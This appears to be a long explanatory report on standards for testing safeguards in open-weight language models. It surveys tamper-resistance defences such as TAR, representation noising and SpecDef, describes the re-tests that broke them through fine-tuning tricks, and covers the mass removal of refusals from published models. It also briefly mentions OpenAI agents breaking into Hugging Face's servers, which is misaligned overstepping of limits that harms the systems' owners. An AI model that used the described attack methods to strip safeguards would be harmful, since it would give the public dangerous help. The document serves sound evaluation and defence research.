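# Standards for Evaluating Safety Measures in Open-Weight AI Models

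## Open-weight models and the measures meant to keep them safe

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can then run the model and change it. The weights are numbers, and a large language model has billions of them. During training, a computer gradually adjusts these numbers until the model's output is close to what the developer wants. The trained weights hold everything the model has learned, from grammar to chemistry, along with any tendency to refuse certain requests.

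Many people call open-weight models "open source", which is mostly inaccurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that developers typically publish the weights but not the training code and data. Some attach restrictive licences, as Meta does with its Llama models. Companies can also provide access to a model without releasing its weights. They can let the public use it through an app or an API (a connection through which other software sends requests to the company's servers), or let customers train their own version on those servers.

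Open-weight models are now capable and widely used. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that the best open models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones on prominent benchmarks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what researchers do not yet know about making such models safe, reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b alone has had more than 3 million downloads a month.

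The case for releasing weights is strong. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) groups the benefits under outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption and a broader spread of power. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone. Speakers of a language that no large company serves can adapt a model to it. Researchers can examine a model's internals, which some safety work requires, and much of what the field knows about the weakness of safeguards comes from people with access to the weights. Open-weight models also have defensive uses. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, used them to investigate a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on leading closed models mistook its forensic work for an attack. *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can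 lack oversight* (CBS News) reports the episode, along with a July 2026 letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, disputed the claim that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely.

### Why a release is final

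In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that cannot be rolled back in this way. OpenAI could stop distributing the model, but it could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded.

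Hosting sites can remove a model, which deters casual users, but anyone determined can find a copy that someone has stored or uploaded elsewhere. Flaws are also harder to fix in an open model than in a closed one, whose operator can fix them for all users at once. The developer of an open model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch, and those who want the flaw have good reason to keep the old file.

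The developer also can no longer monitor what people do with the model. A company that serves a model from its own computers can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. Because Claude runs on a system Anthropic oversees, the company could ban users who had used it for purposes that might support biological weapons development. No one can do this for a model running on a private machine. Tse and colleagues call release one-directional because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them. Any test meant to inform the decision must therefore take place before release and anticipate what other people will do to the model afterwards.

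### Fine-tuning and tampering

People usually modify a downloaded model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on contracts so that it drafts better ones. Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight, which takes a lot of expensive hardware for a large model. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small set of added or selected weights.

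This is so much cheaper because the computer has far fewer numbers to train. The weights in one layer of a model form a grid of, say, 4,000 rows by 4,000 columns, or 16 million numbers. One common technique freezes that grid and adds to it the product of two thin grids, 4,000 by 10 and 10 by 4,000. The product is the same size as the original grid, so it can change every entry, but the computer trains only the 80,000 numbers in the thin grids, 0.5% of the original count. Someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards can make the same saving. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, for less than $200 of computing.

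Tampering is any change to a model's weights or internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text) that weakens its safeguards, whether on purpose or by accident. Researchers have studied fine-tuning the most. Other forms include editing particular weights directly, compressing the model, merging it with another one, and steering its activations while it runs. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get around a safeguard. It leaves the model unchanged and works on closed models as well as open ones.

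Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) say in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that changes to weights and internal states threaten only open-weight models. This is slightly too strong, since researchers have also removed protections from a closed model through its developer's own fine-tuning service. With such a service, however, the developer can watch the training and revoke access.

Accidental tampering matters too, even though the word "tampering" suggests intent. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless datasets can weaken a model's safety training, so a law firm that fine-tunes a model on its contracts may make it less safe without meaning to or noticing. Deliberate removal of safeguards is also common. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and report that modified open image models have become the most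 common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Tamper resistance is how far a safeguard keeps working under tampering of a stated kind and effort. Calling a safeguard "tamper-resistant" therefore means very little unless the effort it withstood is named. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and the realistic aim is to make doing so sufficiently onerous. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) put models with various defences through the same harmful fine-tuning and measured their harmfulness at 21 points. In all 72 runs on defended models, the final harmfulness was higher than at release, by an average of 0.372 on StrongREJECT, a measure of how far a model gives useful answers to harmful requests.

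### The safeguards a standard would judge

A safeguard is a measure meant to keep a model from giving harmful help. Four kinds are built into the weights, so every downloaded copy of the model includes them.

The most familiar safety measure is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model further, after the main training, to decline harmful requests. This changes the model's behaviour but leaves its knowledge largely intact, so it is easy to apply and to reverse. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company's July 2026 account of how it cleared two models for release, states that refusals cannot count as a durable safeguard in an open-weight model. The company cites research that found refusal behaviour concentrated in the first few words of a model's answer.

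Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. The developer trains the model further so that it does badly on a dangerous subject, such as work with pathogens, while keeping its other abilities. But a model that does badly on a subject may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have the knowledge and no longer use it. Tse and colleagues think the evidence suggests the knowledge is still there, because researchers have broken leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the subject.

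Tamper-resistant training tries to make the later attack itself fail. *A Few Steps Further* describes several approaches:

- hardening the model's internal representations against harmful updates;
- simulating attacks during training, so that the model learns under the pressure it will later face;
- reshaping how the model responds to training, so that steps towards harmful behaviour make slow progress;
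- tying harmful fine-tuning to a collapse in general ability, so that a successful attacker is left with a useless model.

Each of these defences depends on the developer's guess about what an attacker will do. Casper and colleagues observe that methods that simulate attacks have so far covered only a narrow class of them, and that defences that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. Outside testers have also found these defences far less resistant than their designers reported.

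Developers can filter training data before they train a model, removing documents on a dangerous subject so that an attacker has to teach the model that subject from scratch rather than uncover knowledge the model already has. In August 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reported joint work with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford in which filtering resisted hostile fine-tuning more than ten times as effectively as defences added after training. Filtering seems to suit whole fields of science, where technical knowledge matters, but to do little for simpler traits such as toxicity. One attempt, on gpt-oss, was ineffective. A model that never learned a subject can also still work from a dangerous document that a user pastes in.

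These differences affect what testers need to measure. After an attack on refusal training, they should check whether the model complies with harmful requests. For unlearning or filtering, they have to measure how much the model can do, because a model that complies may still lack the relevant knowledge.

This group excludes content filters, which are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's replies and block the harmful ones. Many AI services run them, and Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have published such filters, known as guard models, to accompany their open releases. Anyone running the model on their own machine can leave the filter out with no training or expertise, so there is no resistance to measure. The UK AI Security Institute still considers these tools useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as a component for businesses that build products on the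 model. Developers have good reason to supply them, but should get no credit for them in a test of which safety measures withstand attackers.

### Three questions that people run together

An open-weight model raises three separate questions: whether it behaves safely as released, whether its safeguard survives tampering, and whether its release is acceptable. A good answer to one does not imply a good answer to the others. The release of Thinking Machines' two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, shows how the answers can differ.

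The company first tested the unmodified models, using its own evaluations and four outside organisations, and got results similar to those of other open-weight models. It then assumed that the models' refusals would fail, so its staff fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. They found that these versions gave an attacker no more help than comparable open models already did. The company therefore judged that release was unlikely to add material risk.

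So the developer could regard the safeguard as removable and still decide to release the model, because removing it would give people little that they could not already download. Conversely, a safeguard might hold against every attack that a small team could afford and still be inadequate for a model whose hidden abilities would interest a government. A perfect record of refusals on the day of release is no evidence of whether those refusals will survive fine-tuning a week later. Tse and colleagues similarly keep these matters separate. They use a safeguard's durability as one input to their estimate of the remaining risk, and base the choice of how to release the model on that estimate.

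A standard for evaluating safeguards mainly addresses whether they would survive the model's release. It provides evidence for deciding whether to release the model, a decision that also depends on what other models offer and how much risk a society will accept.

### What a standard has to settle

Casper and colleagues state that the field has no standard procedures for tampering tests. They acknowledge two recent toolkits, including one from Dombrowski and colleagues, but find that neither fully handles the variety of attacks, the sensitivity of results to an attacker's training settings, or the competing ways of measuring effort. If one team reported that its safeguard withstood a thousand training steps and another reported that its safeguard withstood an afternoon's work on a rented machine, a reader could not tell which safeguard was stronger. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026)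 point out in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that evaluation practice developed around closed models. Few developers of open-weight models publish tampering tests. Thinking Machines, which did publish one, describes its approach as "a high-level framework, not a complete release standard".

A standard would first have to specify who the attacker is, what skills and equipment they have, and which changes they may make to the model. It would set an attack budget in units that can be compared across tests, and specify how hard testers must search within that budget for the most damaging attack, since a weak attack makes any defence look stronger than it is. It would define the harmful outcome to measure, and how much general ability a model may lose before the safeguard, or the attack, counts as a failure. It would name the other models and tools to use as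 a baseline for judging any added danger. It would also specify who runs the tests and what they must publish, including the attacks that worked. Finally, it would set a decision rule that links each result to a choice about release.

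## Early tests that overstated protection

The argument for a testing standard rests largely on events in 2024, when two research teams published encouraging results for defences of open-weight models, and a third team repeated their tests and got much worse results. The models had seven or eight billion parameters and are now well out of date. Their scores are a poor guide to the best defences of 2026, but testers can still make all the same mistakes.

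### Training against simulated attacks

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights in steps, once for each small batch of examples. In 2024, a handful of steps was enough to strip the usual refusal training or unlearning from an open-weight model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presented a defence called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which was meant to withstand far more steps. The researchers built it into Llama 3 8B Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion parameters.

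TAR begins with a form of unlearning that pushes the model's internal activations on dangerous text towards random noise. A second phase hardens the result by rehearsing the attack. In each of 750 rounds, the developer's computer does the following:

1. It fine-tunes the model for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. It measures how uncertain the attacked model remains when it predicts dangerous text it has not seen.
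3. It goes back to the weights from before the attack and adjusts them so that the same attack would leave more uncertainty.
4. In the same adjustment, it keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary text close to what it was.

The training minimises a weighted sum of two penalties:

total penalty = λ × (average penalty after a simulated attack) + (penalty for changes on ordinary text)

The first penalty is low when the attacked model is still uncertain. λ sets how much general ability the developer will give up for resistance. With λ at 1, the model answered 40.8% of dangerous-knowledge questions correctly after attack and 62.5% of general-knowledge questions. The team chose a λ of 4, which gave 31.3% and 54.9%.

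Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the outcome of a 64-step attack would take too much computation, so the team treated each attack as a fixed shift added to the weights. When they rewarded the model for making the attacker's training error large, the error rose sharply in the first few steps but soon fell again. They rewarded uncertainty instead, which kept the error high throughout the simulated attack.

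### What the designers tested and reported

The team measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge close to the dangerous material rather than the material itself. Each has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

For the first version of the paper, in August 2024, the team attacked the model using up to 28 sets of fine-tuning settings, which the paper calls "adversaries". Most attacks ran for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000. Without any defence, the model scored 70.5% on the biosecurity questions. With TAR, it scored 24.0% before the attacks and an average of 31.3% after them. With four other defences, it scored between 57% and 60% after the attacks. In one test, the attacker's training error stayed high for all 1,000 steps, although TAR's training had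 simulated only 64.

Tamirisa and colleagues reported several weaknesses in TAR. It did not withstand parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and it lowered the model's general-knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.9%. A separate version meant to protect refusals did little. After tampering, 63.9% of jailbreak attempts succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The team tested only fine-tuning, though there are many other ways to alter weights, and warned that attackers can eventually get around any such defence.

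One of their experiments shows how closely the protection depended on the attacks rehearsed in training. A two-stage attack had broken an earlier version of TAR, raising its biosecurity score to 63.9%. After the team added a short form of that attack to the training, the full attack produced a score of only 24.7%. They took this as a sign that developers could patch weaknesses one by one, and expected the problem with parameter-efficient fine-tuning to be easy to fix too. But developers can patch only the attacks that someone has already found, and an attacker can use a different one.

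The claims for TAR were then scaled back. On 14 October 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues announced in their code repository that they had found data contamination. The text meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities contained a good deal of biology, so the training had been protecting some of the knowledge it was supposed to remove. They trained a new model and asked people to test that one instead. Anyone reporting a TAR result therefore needs to specify which of the two models was tested, and a standard would have to tie every result to an exact model file and require new tests after retraining.

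Tamirisa and colleagues also revised their abstract. They first claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", but changed "thousands" to "hundreds" in the fourth version, posted on 10 February 2025. They had also called tamper resistance "a tractable problem", while in the abstract published at the ICLR 2025 conference they say only that progress is possible. The revised tests use 26 attacks in biosecurity and 24 each in chemical security and cybersecurity, with 500 steps as the default. The average score after attack rose from 31.3% to 35.2%, even though the default attack was half as long. In an appendix, they acknowledge the contamination and an error in how they handled random seeds, and describe the resistance as consistent only up to 500 steps. By then an outside team had run its own tests of TAR.

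### Running the same attack five times

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), from Princeton University and Google, re-tested TAR and a second defence, representation noising. They chose these two because the designers had clearly stated what attacks the defences were meant to resist. They used only those kinds of attack and checked with both design teams that they had reproduced the methods correctly.

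In 2024, Domenic Rosati and colleagues proposed representation noising, which trains a model so that its activations on harmful questions and answers resemble random noise. They applied it to Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat and reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

Fine-tuning normally shuffles the training examples into an order determined by a starting number called a random seed. The original code for representation noising had shuffling turned off, so every run gave the same result. As a small first change, Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on and ran each attack five times with different seeds, keeping the same model, data, settings and scoring. They tried three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. At two of the three, the worst of the five runs left the defended model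 almost as harmful as an undefended one.

They found the same with TAR. They repeated three attacks from the original paper, which had reported two as complete failures and one as a partial success, with a biosecurity score of about 45%. Over five runs, the best result for each attack was above 60%, close to the undefended model's score. The original figures fell within the range of the new runs, but that range was very wide and each figure was a single draw from it.

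This matters more to a defender than ordinary experimental noise. If an attack has a 30% chance of success on each run, the chance that at least one of five independent runs succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The attacker needs only one good copy and can delete the rest. A standard should therefore set a minimum number of runs and require testers to report the most damaging one. The average is also useful because it indicates how many attempts an attacker would need.

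### Other software and other settings

Both defence teams had written their own code for the attacks, so Qi and colleagues then re-ran the attacks with Hugging Face's widely used trainer. Against representation noising, the attacks now succeeded more often and more consistently, and the model became as vulnerable as one with no defence. Against TAR, the attacks generally became more stable. The two programs calculated the training error slightly differently, so the test did not perfectly isolate the effect of changing the software. Even so, an attacker would probably start with the popular program. Testers need to use a well-tried implementation and publish it, because a poorly implemented attack can make a weak defence look strong.

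Qi and colleagues next examined the attack settings. One of TAR's original attacks gave erratic results and sometimes failed, but it became reliable when they changed only how the size of the training steps varied over the run. They had found this weakness by monitoring the training. In the first few steps of an attack on TAR, the adjustments became enormous and the training error spiked, which probably damaged the model and spoiled the attack. When they made the opening steps smaller, the error fell smoothly towards zero.

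TAR's designers chose their training objective partly to avoid a defence that worked only in the opening steps, but the re-test suggests that they did not fully succeed. It also shows the value of adaptive attacks, which testers build for a particular defence, because the original fixed list of attacks missed the weakness. A standard needs to specify which settings testers may vary and how thoroughly they must search them, and to allow attacks that exploit the way a defence works.

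The designers averaged their results across attacks, which hid a weakness they had found. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 biosecurity attacks used the same fine-tuning approach on the same data, with different settings. Only two used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which defeated the defence. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two bring it back to 70%. The average is about 28%, which looks like near-total protection, yet anyone who uses one of the two successful attacks can recover the knowledge. Adding more weak attacks would lower the average further. The headline figure should be the worst result within the stated limits, reported alongside the full list of results.

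### Asking the question differently

Qi and colleagues raised the first TAR model's score on the WMDP test without changing its weights. The standard test presents a bare question and checks which of the letters A, B, C and D the model considers most likely as its next output. Scored this way, the model got about 25% and seemed to be guessing. The researchers then put the same questions in the usual chat format for Llama 3. Because the model tended to reply in full sentences instead of starting with a letter, they had GPT-4o, and separately human readers, identify the option each reply chose. The score rose to more than 45%.

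So the model still had some of the knowledge, and the original test had missed it. The retrained TAR model did not show the same jump. Testers can't try every possible wording, but a standard can require them to use several reasonable formats and check full written answers. They should do this both before and after any attack, since a starting score that is too low makes the safeguard look better than it is.

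When Qi and colleagues tested representation noising, they kept the original measure of harmfulness and added two other sets of harmful requests to check whether the conclusion held across measures. This is a sensible precaution when designers have developed a defence with one particular test in mind.

### Damage outside the test

A defence can also score well by breaking the model. The retrained TAR model handled the chat format better than the first one but answered harmless biology questions worse. Qi and colleagues wrote 100 such questions, including "What is microbiology?", and the retrained model often replied with nonsense. The replies' average perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for a second language model to predict, was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the retrained one.

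The damage went well beyond biology. The following scores, all percentages, come from Qi and colleagues:

| Test | No defence | First TAR model | Retrained TAR model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
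| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

TAR's designers relied mainly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, to measure how much their biosecurity defence weakened the model's other abilities. They described the loss as modest, which was true on MMLU, but the same model could hardly do school mathematics, often because its written answers made no sense. Few people would choose to use it, however well it resisted attack.

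The last two rows show a different side effect. The training that made the model worse at questions about biological weapons also weakened its ordinary refusals, so it answered more harmful requests of other kinds. A developer who tested only for biological knowledge would have missed this. A standard would need to cover written tasks as well as multiple choice, harmless subjects close to the dangerous one, and the safeguards the model already had.

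### Hidden knowledge

Both defences were supposed to remove harmful information. Qi and colleagues proposed checking this by training the model further on unrelated material. If the model has really lost its knowledge of a subject, this training should not bring that knowledge back, because the material does not contain it.

Neither defence passed. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples restored much of the harmful behaviour in the model protected by representation noising. The model protected by TAR largely recovered its biosecurity score after the researchers fine-tuned it only on the text TAR's designers had used to preserve ordinary abilities.

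The TAR result has a possible complication, since that text had once contained too much biology. Qi and colleagues tested the retrained model, which was meant to fix this. A separate 2024 study by Jakub Łucki and colleagues also supports their broader conclusion, having found hidden knowledge in models that had been through other unlearning methods. Qi and colleagues recommend using the word "unlearning" cautiously unless a model has passed tests like this one.

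### How large the gap is

TAR and representation noising were part of a wider pattern. A survey by Casper and colleagues compared the results reported by designers of defences with those of second-party testers, who did not design the safeguard. Designers often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. As far as the survey team knew, the strongest resistance that second-party testers had confirmed was to several hundred steps.

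These figures are often quoted together, but they use different units. A step usually covers many examples. At 50 examples per step, 10,000 examples take 200 steps, so a claim of "ten thousand examples" and a finding of "a few hundred steps" could describe the same attack. Dividing one number by the other therefore doesn't show how much the claim was exaggerated.

The evidence is firmer where the original claim and the later test can be compared directly. TAR's first paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but Qi and colleagues repeatedly broke the retrained model with attacks of 1,000 steps. They also defeated representation noising with its designers' own attack, changing only the order of the examples. Both defences were weaker than first reported, but two defences on small models cannot establish how large the gap usually is. Qi and colleagues do not claim otherwise,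 and present their work as showing how easily testing can go wrong.

The same problem had already appeared in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs subtly altered to fool a model. For about a decade, researchers had published defences against them, some at leading conferences, and other researchers kept breaking those defences with slightly different attacks. Nicholas Carlini, who broke some of them, also worked on the TAR re-test.

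### What a narrow claim is worth

The designers can reasonably reply that they never promised protection against everything. Rosati and colleagues said that high learning rates could defeat representation noising. Tamirisa and colleagues assumed an attacker with limited computing power, excluded attackers who could spend a large part of the cost of training a new model, and called tamper resistance a supplement to other measures. Withstanding several hundred fine-tuning steps would also be progress, since Casper and colleagues report that ordinary safety training and unlearning usually fail within dozens.

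A limited defence could also help people who mean no harm. In one TAR experiment, the team fine-tuned the protected model on economics for 800 steps. Its score on economics questions rose from 56.7% to 64.2%, while its biosecurity score stayed at 24.0%. A business could have improved the model's economics this way without accidentally removing the safeguard. But the experiment tested only one harmless subject with one set of settings, and training on unrelated text later restored biosecurity knowledge, so other choices could remove the safeguard. Qi and colleagues still agree that protection against accidents is worth having, as long as developers do not present it as protection against determined attackers.

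This defence is weaker for some failures than for others. It may be fair to exclude an attacker who invents a new way of editing weights, but not one who reruns the same attack with a different seed, since that takes no skill and requires only another run. If the claim covers fine-tuning in general, it also covers parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

Qi and colleagues suggest following the example of burglary ratings for safes. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating does not mean that nobody can open the safe, but it lets a buyer decide whether 15 minutes is long enough for the alarm to bring someone. They likewise advise developers to state which changes to the model a defence covers, attack the defence as hard as possible within those limits, and narrow the claim if the defence fails.

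A rating of this kind for TAR would specify the retrained model and a limit of 500 steps of full fine-tuning, and it would exclude parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Readers could then see that the protection does not cover one of the most common and least compute-intensive ways to change a model.

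## The attacker and the changes the attacker may make

The TL-15 rating for safes specifies who attacks the safe, with what tools and for how long. A rating for a model's safeguard needs the same three elements, and the time limit means little until testers specify who the attacker is and what they may do to the model.

### Four levels of attacker

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese model developer. They sort potential attackers into four tiers by skill and resources:

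| Tier | What they have | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Standard software for running models | Use published jailbreaks and ready-made bypass tools, without changing the weights |
| Skilled developers | One server and publicly available tools | Parameter-efficient fine-tuning and model editing |
| Professional teams | Engineering staff | Full fine-tuning, model editing and work on the software around the model |
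| Well-resourced actors | Expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's | In principle, whatever the original developer could do |

Naming a tier commits a developer to particular tests. If a safeguard is supposed to stop skilled developers, testers must be free to use parameter-efficient fine-tuning on it. TAR would fail that test, as its designers acknowledged, even though it withstood several hundred steps of full fine-tuning, which the framework places a tier higher. Since a defence can resist a demanding attack but fail against one that takes fewer resources, each tier has to include every attack available in the tiers below it. A developer should not claim a tier after testing only its most demanding attack.

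What attackers in a given tier can do also depends on the size of the model. One server is enough to retrain a model with eight billion parameters. The largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that Tse and colleagues expect most of the risk of repurposing to come from well-resourced actors. Evaluators applying a standard would have to assess what a skilled developer can do with each model separately.

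A tier describes people, and testers still have to turn it into a procedure. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) offers a precise way to do this for fine-tuning. An attack protocol states which weights the attacker trains, which training algorithm they use, how they set the size of each step, and what they leave to chance, such as the order of the examples. The result is the number of steps until the attack succeeds:

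τ = the smallest t for which E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε

Here θₜ is the model's weights after t steps, and L is the model's error on the attacker's data, so a low L means the model has learned what the attacker wanted. The tester chooses ε, the level of error that counts as success. E is the average over all sources of randomness. If the error never falls to ε, τ is infinite.

Two laboratories that used the same protocol and the same ε could compare their values of τ. But averaging across runs can hide a successful attack among several failed ones. A standard could keep the definition and apply it to the most damaging run instead of the average.

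### One stripped copy serves everyone

A professional team can remove a safeguard and publish the resulting model, which ordinary users can then download and run. A safeguard that stops the first two tiers therefore doesn't limit the threat to the few attackers who can remove it themselves. Tse and colleagues consider this interaction between tiers more important than any tier alone.

People already remove the refusals from open-weight models on a large scale. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the AI security firm 10a Labs, found 3,471 of these modified models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 for every original, in formats that suit home computers. At least 1,055 accounts produced originals and at least 1,011 redistributed them, but only 24% of the producers did both. Most producers published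 a single model. The people who repackage these models don't need to know how to remove refusals, and their copies remain on other accounts and sites if the producer loses interest or the producer's account disappears.

The work has also become much easier. According to 10a Labs, it required a working knowledge of a model's internals until November 2025, when a new tool reduced it to a single command. The number of new originals then rose from about 89 a month to about 338. In tests reported in *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, May 2026), the Financial Times removed the guardrails from a Llama 3.3 model in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The tool's developer told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total.

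Attackers' abilities at each tier therefore change over time. By 2026, an ordinary user could make a change that had required a skilled developer in 2024. A standard would need to date its tier descriptions and review them, or it would soon understate what attackers in the lowest tier can do.

These counts have limits. 10a Labs counted repositories, several of which may hold the same weights, and used a language model to sort them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reported 11,598 stripped models on Hugging Face, but it covered a different period and used its own definitions, so the two figures don't show a trend. Its average of 15,461 downloads per model is a poor estimate of a typical model's downloads, because each of the ten most popular had more than 2.5 million. Downloads also don't measure harm. 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects that used or recommended stripped models and judged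 a quarter of those projects explicitly malicious. The rest could have served legitimate or harmful purposes.

Even so, redistribution changes which attacker a test should simulate. For harm by the general public, the relevant attacker is the most capable person willing to publish a copy of the model with its safeguards removed. Hobbyists and companies are clearly willing. A government laboratory that had spent months extracting a dangerous ability might well keep the result to itself, in which case the main concern is its own use of the model. A developer needs to consider both cases and can't dismiss the first by arguing that most users lack the skill to tamper with the model.

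### When resistance to a weak attacker still has value

*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, noted that safeguards may help against some misuse even if skilled people can reverse them. The value of that help depends largely on what happens after the first person reverses a safeguard.

Small obstacles seem to influence what people use. 10a Labs found that the growth in software built on stripped models followed ease of installation more closely than the number of models available. In the documentation of the projects it examined, 43% mentioned one convenient download service and 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that many users choose what is easiest to install. A safeguard that makes a stripped copy slower to appear, harder to run or noticeably worse could reduce casual misuse for a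 while. Tse and colleagues make a similar case for content filters.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of decisions to release or withhold weights, suggests a way to weigh such benefits. It separates sophisticated actors, who may get an adequate substitute elsewhere, from attackers whom only an easy public release would enable. It also counts the time and cost for defenders to get their own substitute. The same considerations apply to safeguards. A safeguard that delays a capable group by an afternoon achieves almost nothing against that group, but it may still be valuable if it keeps a much larger number of impulsive users away from dangerous help for several months and nobody publishes a copy with the safeguard removed in the meantime.

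A safeguard would be even more valuable if removing it took so much money and expertise that the only people able to do it had no wish to share the result. Refusal training takes far less money and expertise to remove.

Some defences also work only against attacks far weaker than a determined attacker would choose. In *TamperBench*, a toolkit for testing tamper resistance, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) adjusted two defences to withstand a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning that they had weakened by limiting it to 64 steps and making only 2% of the training data harmful. In the best case, a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 is the most harmful. Against the full-strength attack, every version of both defences ended at 0.82 or higher.

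The weakened attack resembles one real situation, in which a business fine-tunes a model on a large collection of documents without noticing that a few are harmful. The developer could truthfully claim that the defence gives such a business some protection, but not that it would hinder an attacker, who can choose how much of the data is harmful and how long to train.

### Accidents need a different test

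The four tiers rank people by ability and don't account for intent, though a professional team can destroy a safeguard by accident. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a safety regime from a security regime. In the safety regime, nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard, and the purpose of resistance is to prevent accidental misuse. The security regime, which the four tiers subdivide, includes motivated attackers with varying skills and budgets.

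People routinely modify models, which creates many opportunities for accidents. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, traced 21% of downloads to fine-tuned models, 16% to models given further general training, and 4% to compressed models.

*SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for text-to-image models, gives an unusually careful definition of someone who weakens a model's safeguards by accident. This "unintentional adversary" fine-tunes the model on harmless data, ordinary or specialist, with a standard training method. They do not know what the developer removed from the model and do not want to restore it. A safeguard passes if the model's output becomes hardly any more unsafe after this fine-tuning. The definition would suit language models equally well, and testers would need to collect a range of realistic, harmless fine-tuning jobs to apply it.

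How well a defence works against accidental damage is a poor guide to how well it works against deliberate attack, and vice versa. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on harmless data, after which its harmfulness averaged 0.35, compared with 0.26 for a version with a defence called CRL, which reshapes the model's internal representations. Under malicious attacks, both versions averaged 0.85. A developer could fairly advertise CRL as some help against accidents, but it would not help a buyer worried about sabotage.

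Rosati and colleagues built a defence whose value depends almost entirely on the regime. Fine-tuning works by moving the weights a little way in whichever direction reduces the error. Where the error changes direction sharply, which mathematicians call high curvature, large steps overshoot and the computer has to take small ones. For the best method of this kind on an idealised problem, the number of steps needed is roughly

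k ≥ √(2Ld² / ε) − 1

where L is the limit on the curvature, d is the distance from the starting weights to the ones the attacker wants, and ε is the error the attacker will tolerate. If the developer makes L 10,000 times larger, the attacker needs about 100 times as many steps.

The defence, SpecDef, raises the curvature by stretching some of the model's weight matrices in the directions in which each already amplifies its input most. It then inserts an extra layer that undoes the stretching, so the model's answers stay the same. However, anyone who fine-tunes the model must use extremely small steps, and if the stretching is strong enough, the steps become too small to have any useful effect. Altering ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took under 15 seconds.

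This slows down a person who fine-tunes in the usual way and knows nothing about the defence. Rosati and colleagues also proved that an attacker who knows enough can restore fast training with only a proportionate increase in the size of the model. Their proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training, including SpecDef. They conclude that protection in the security regime will need a different kind of method.

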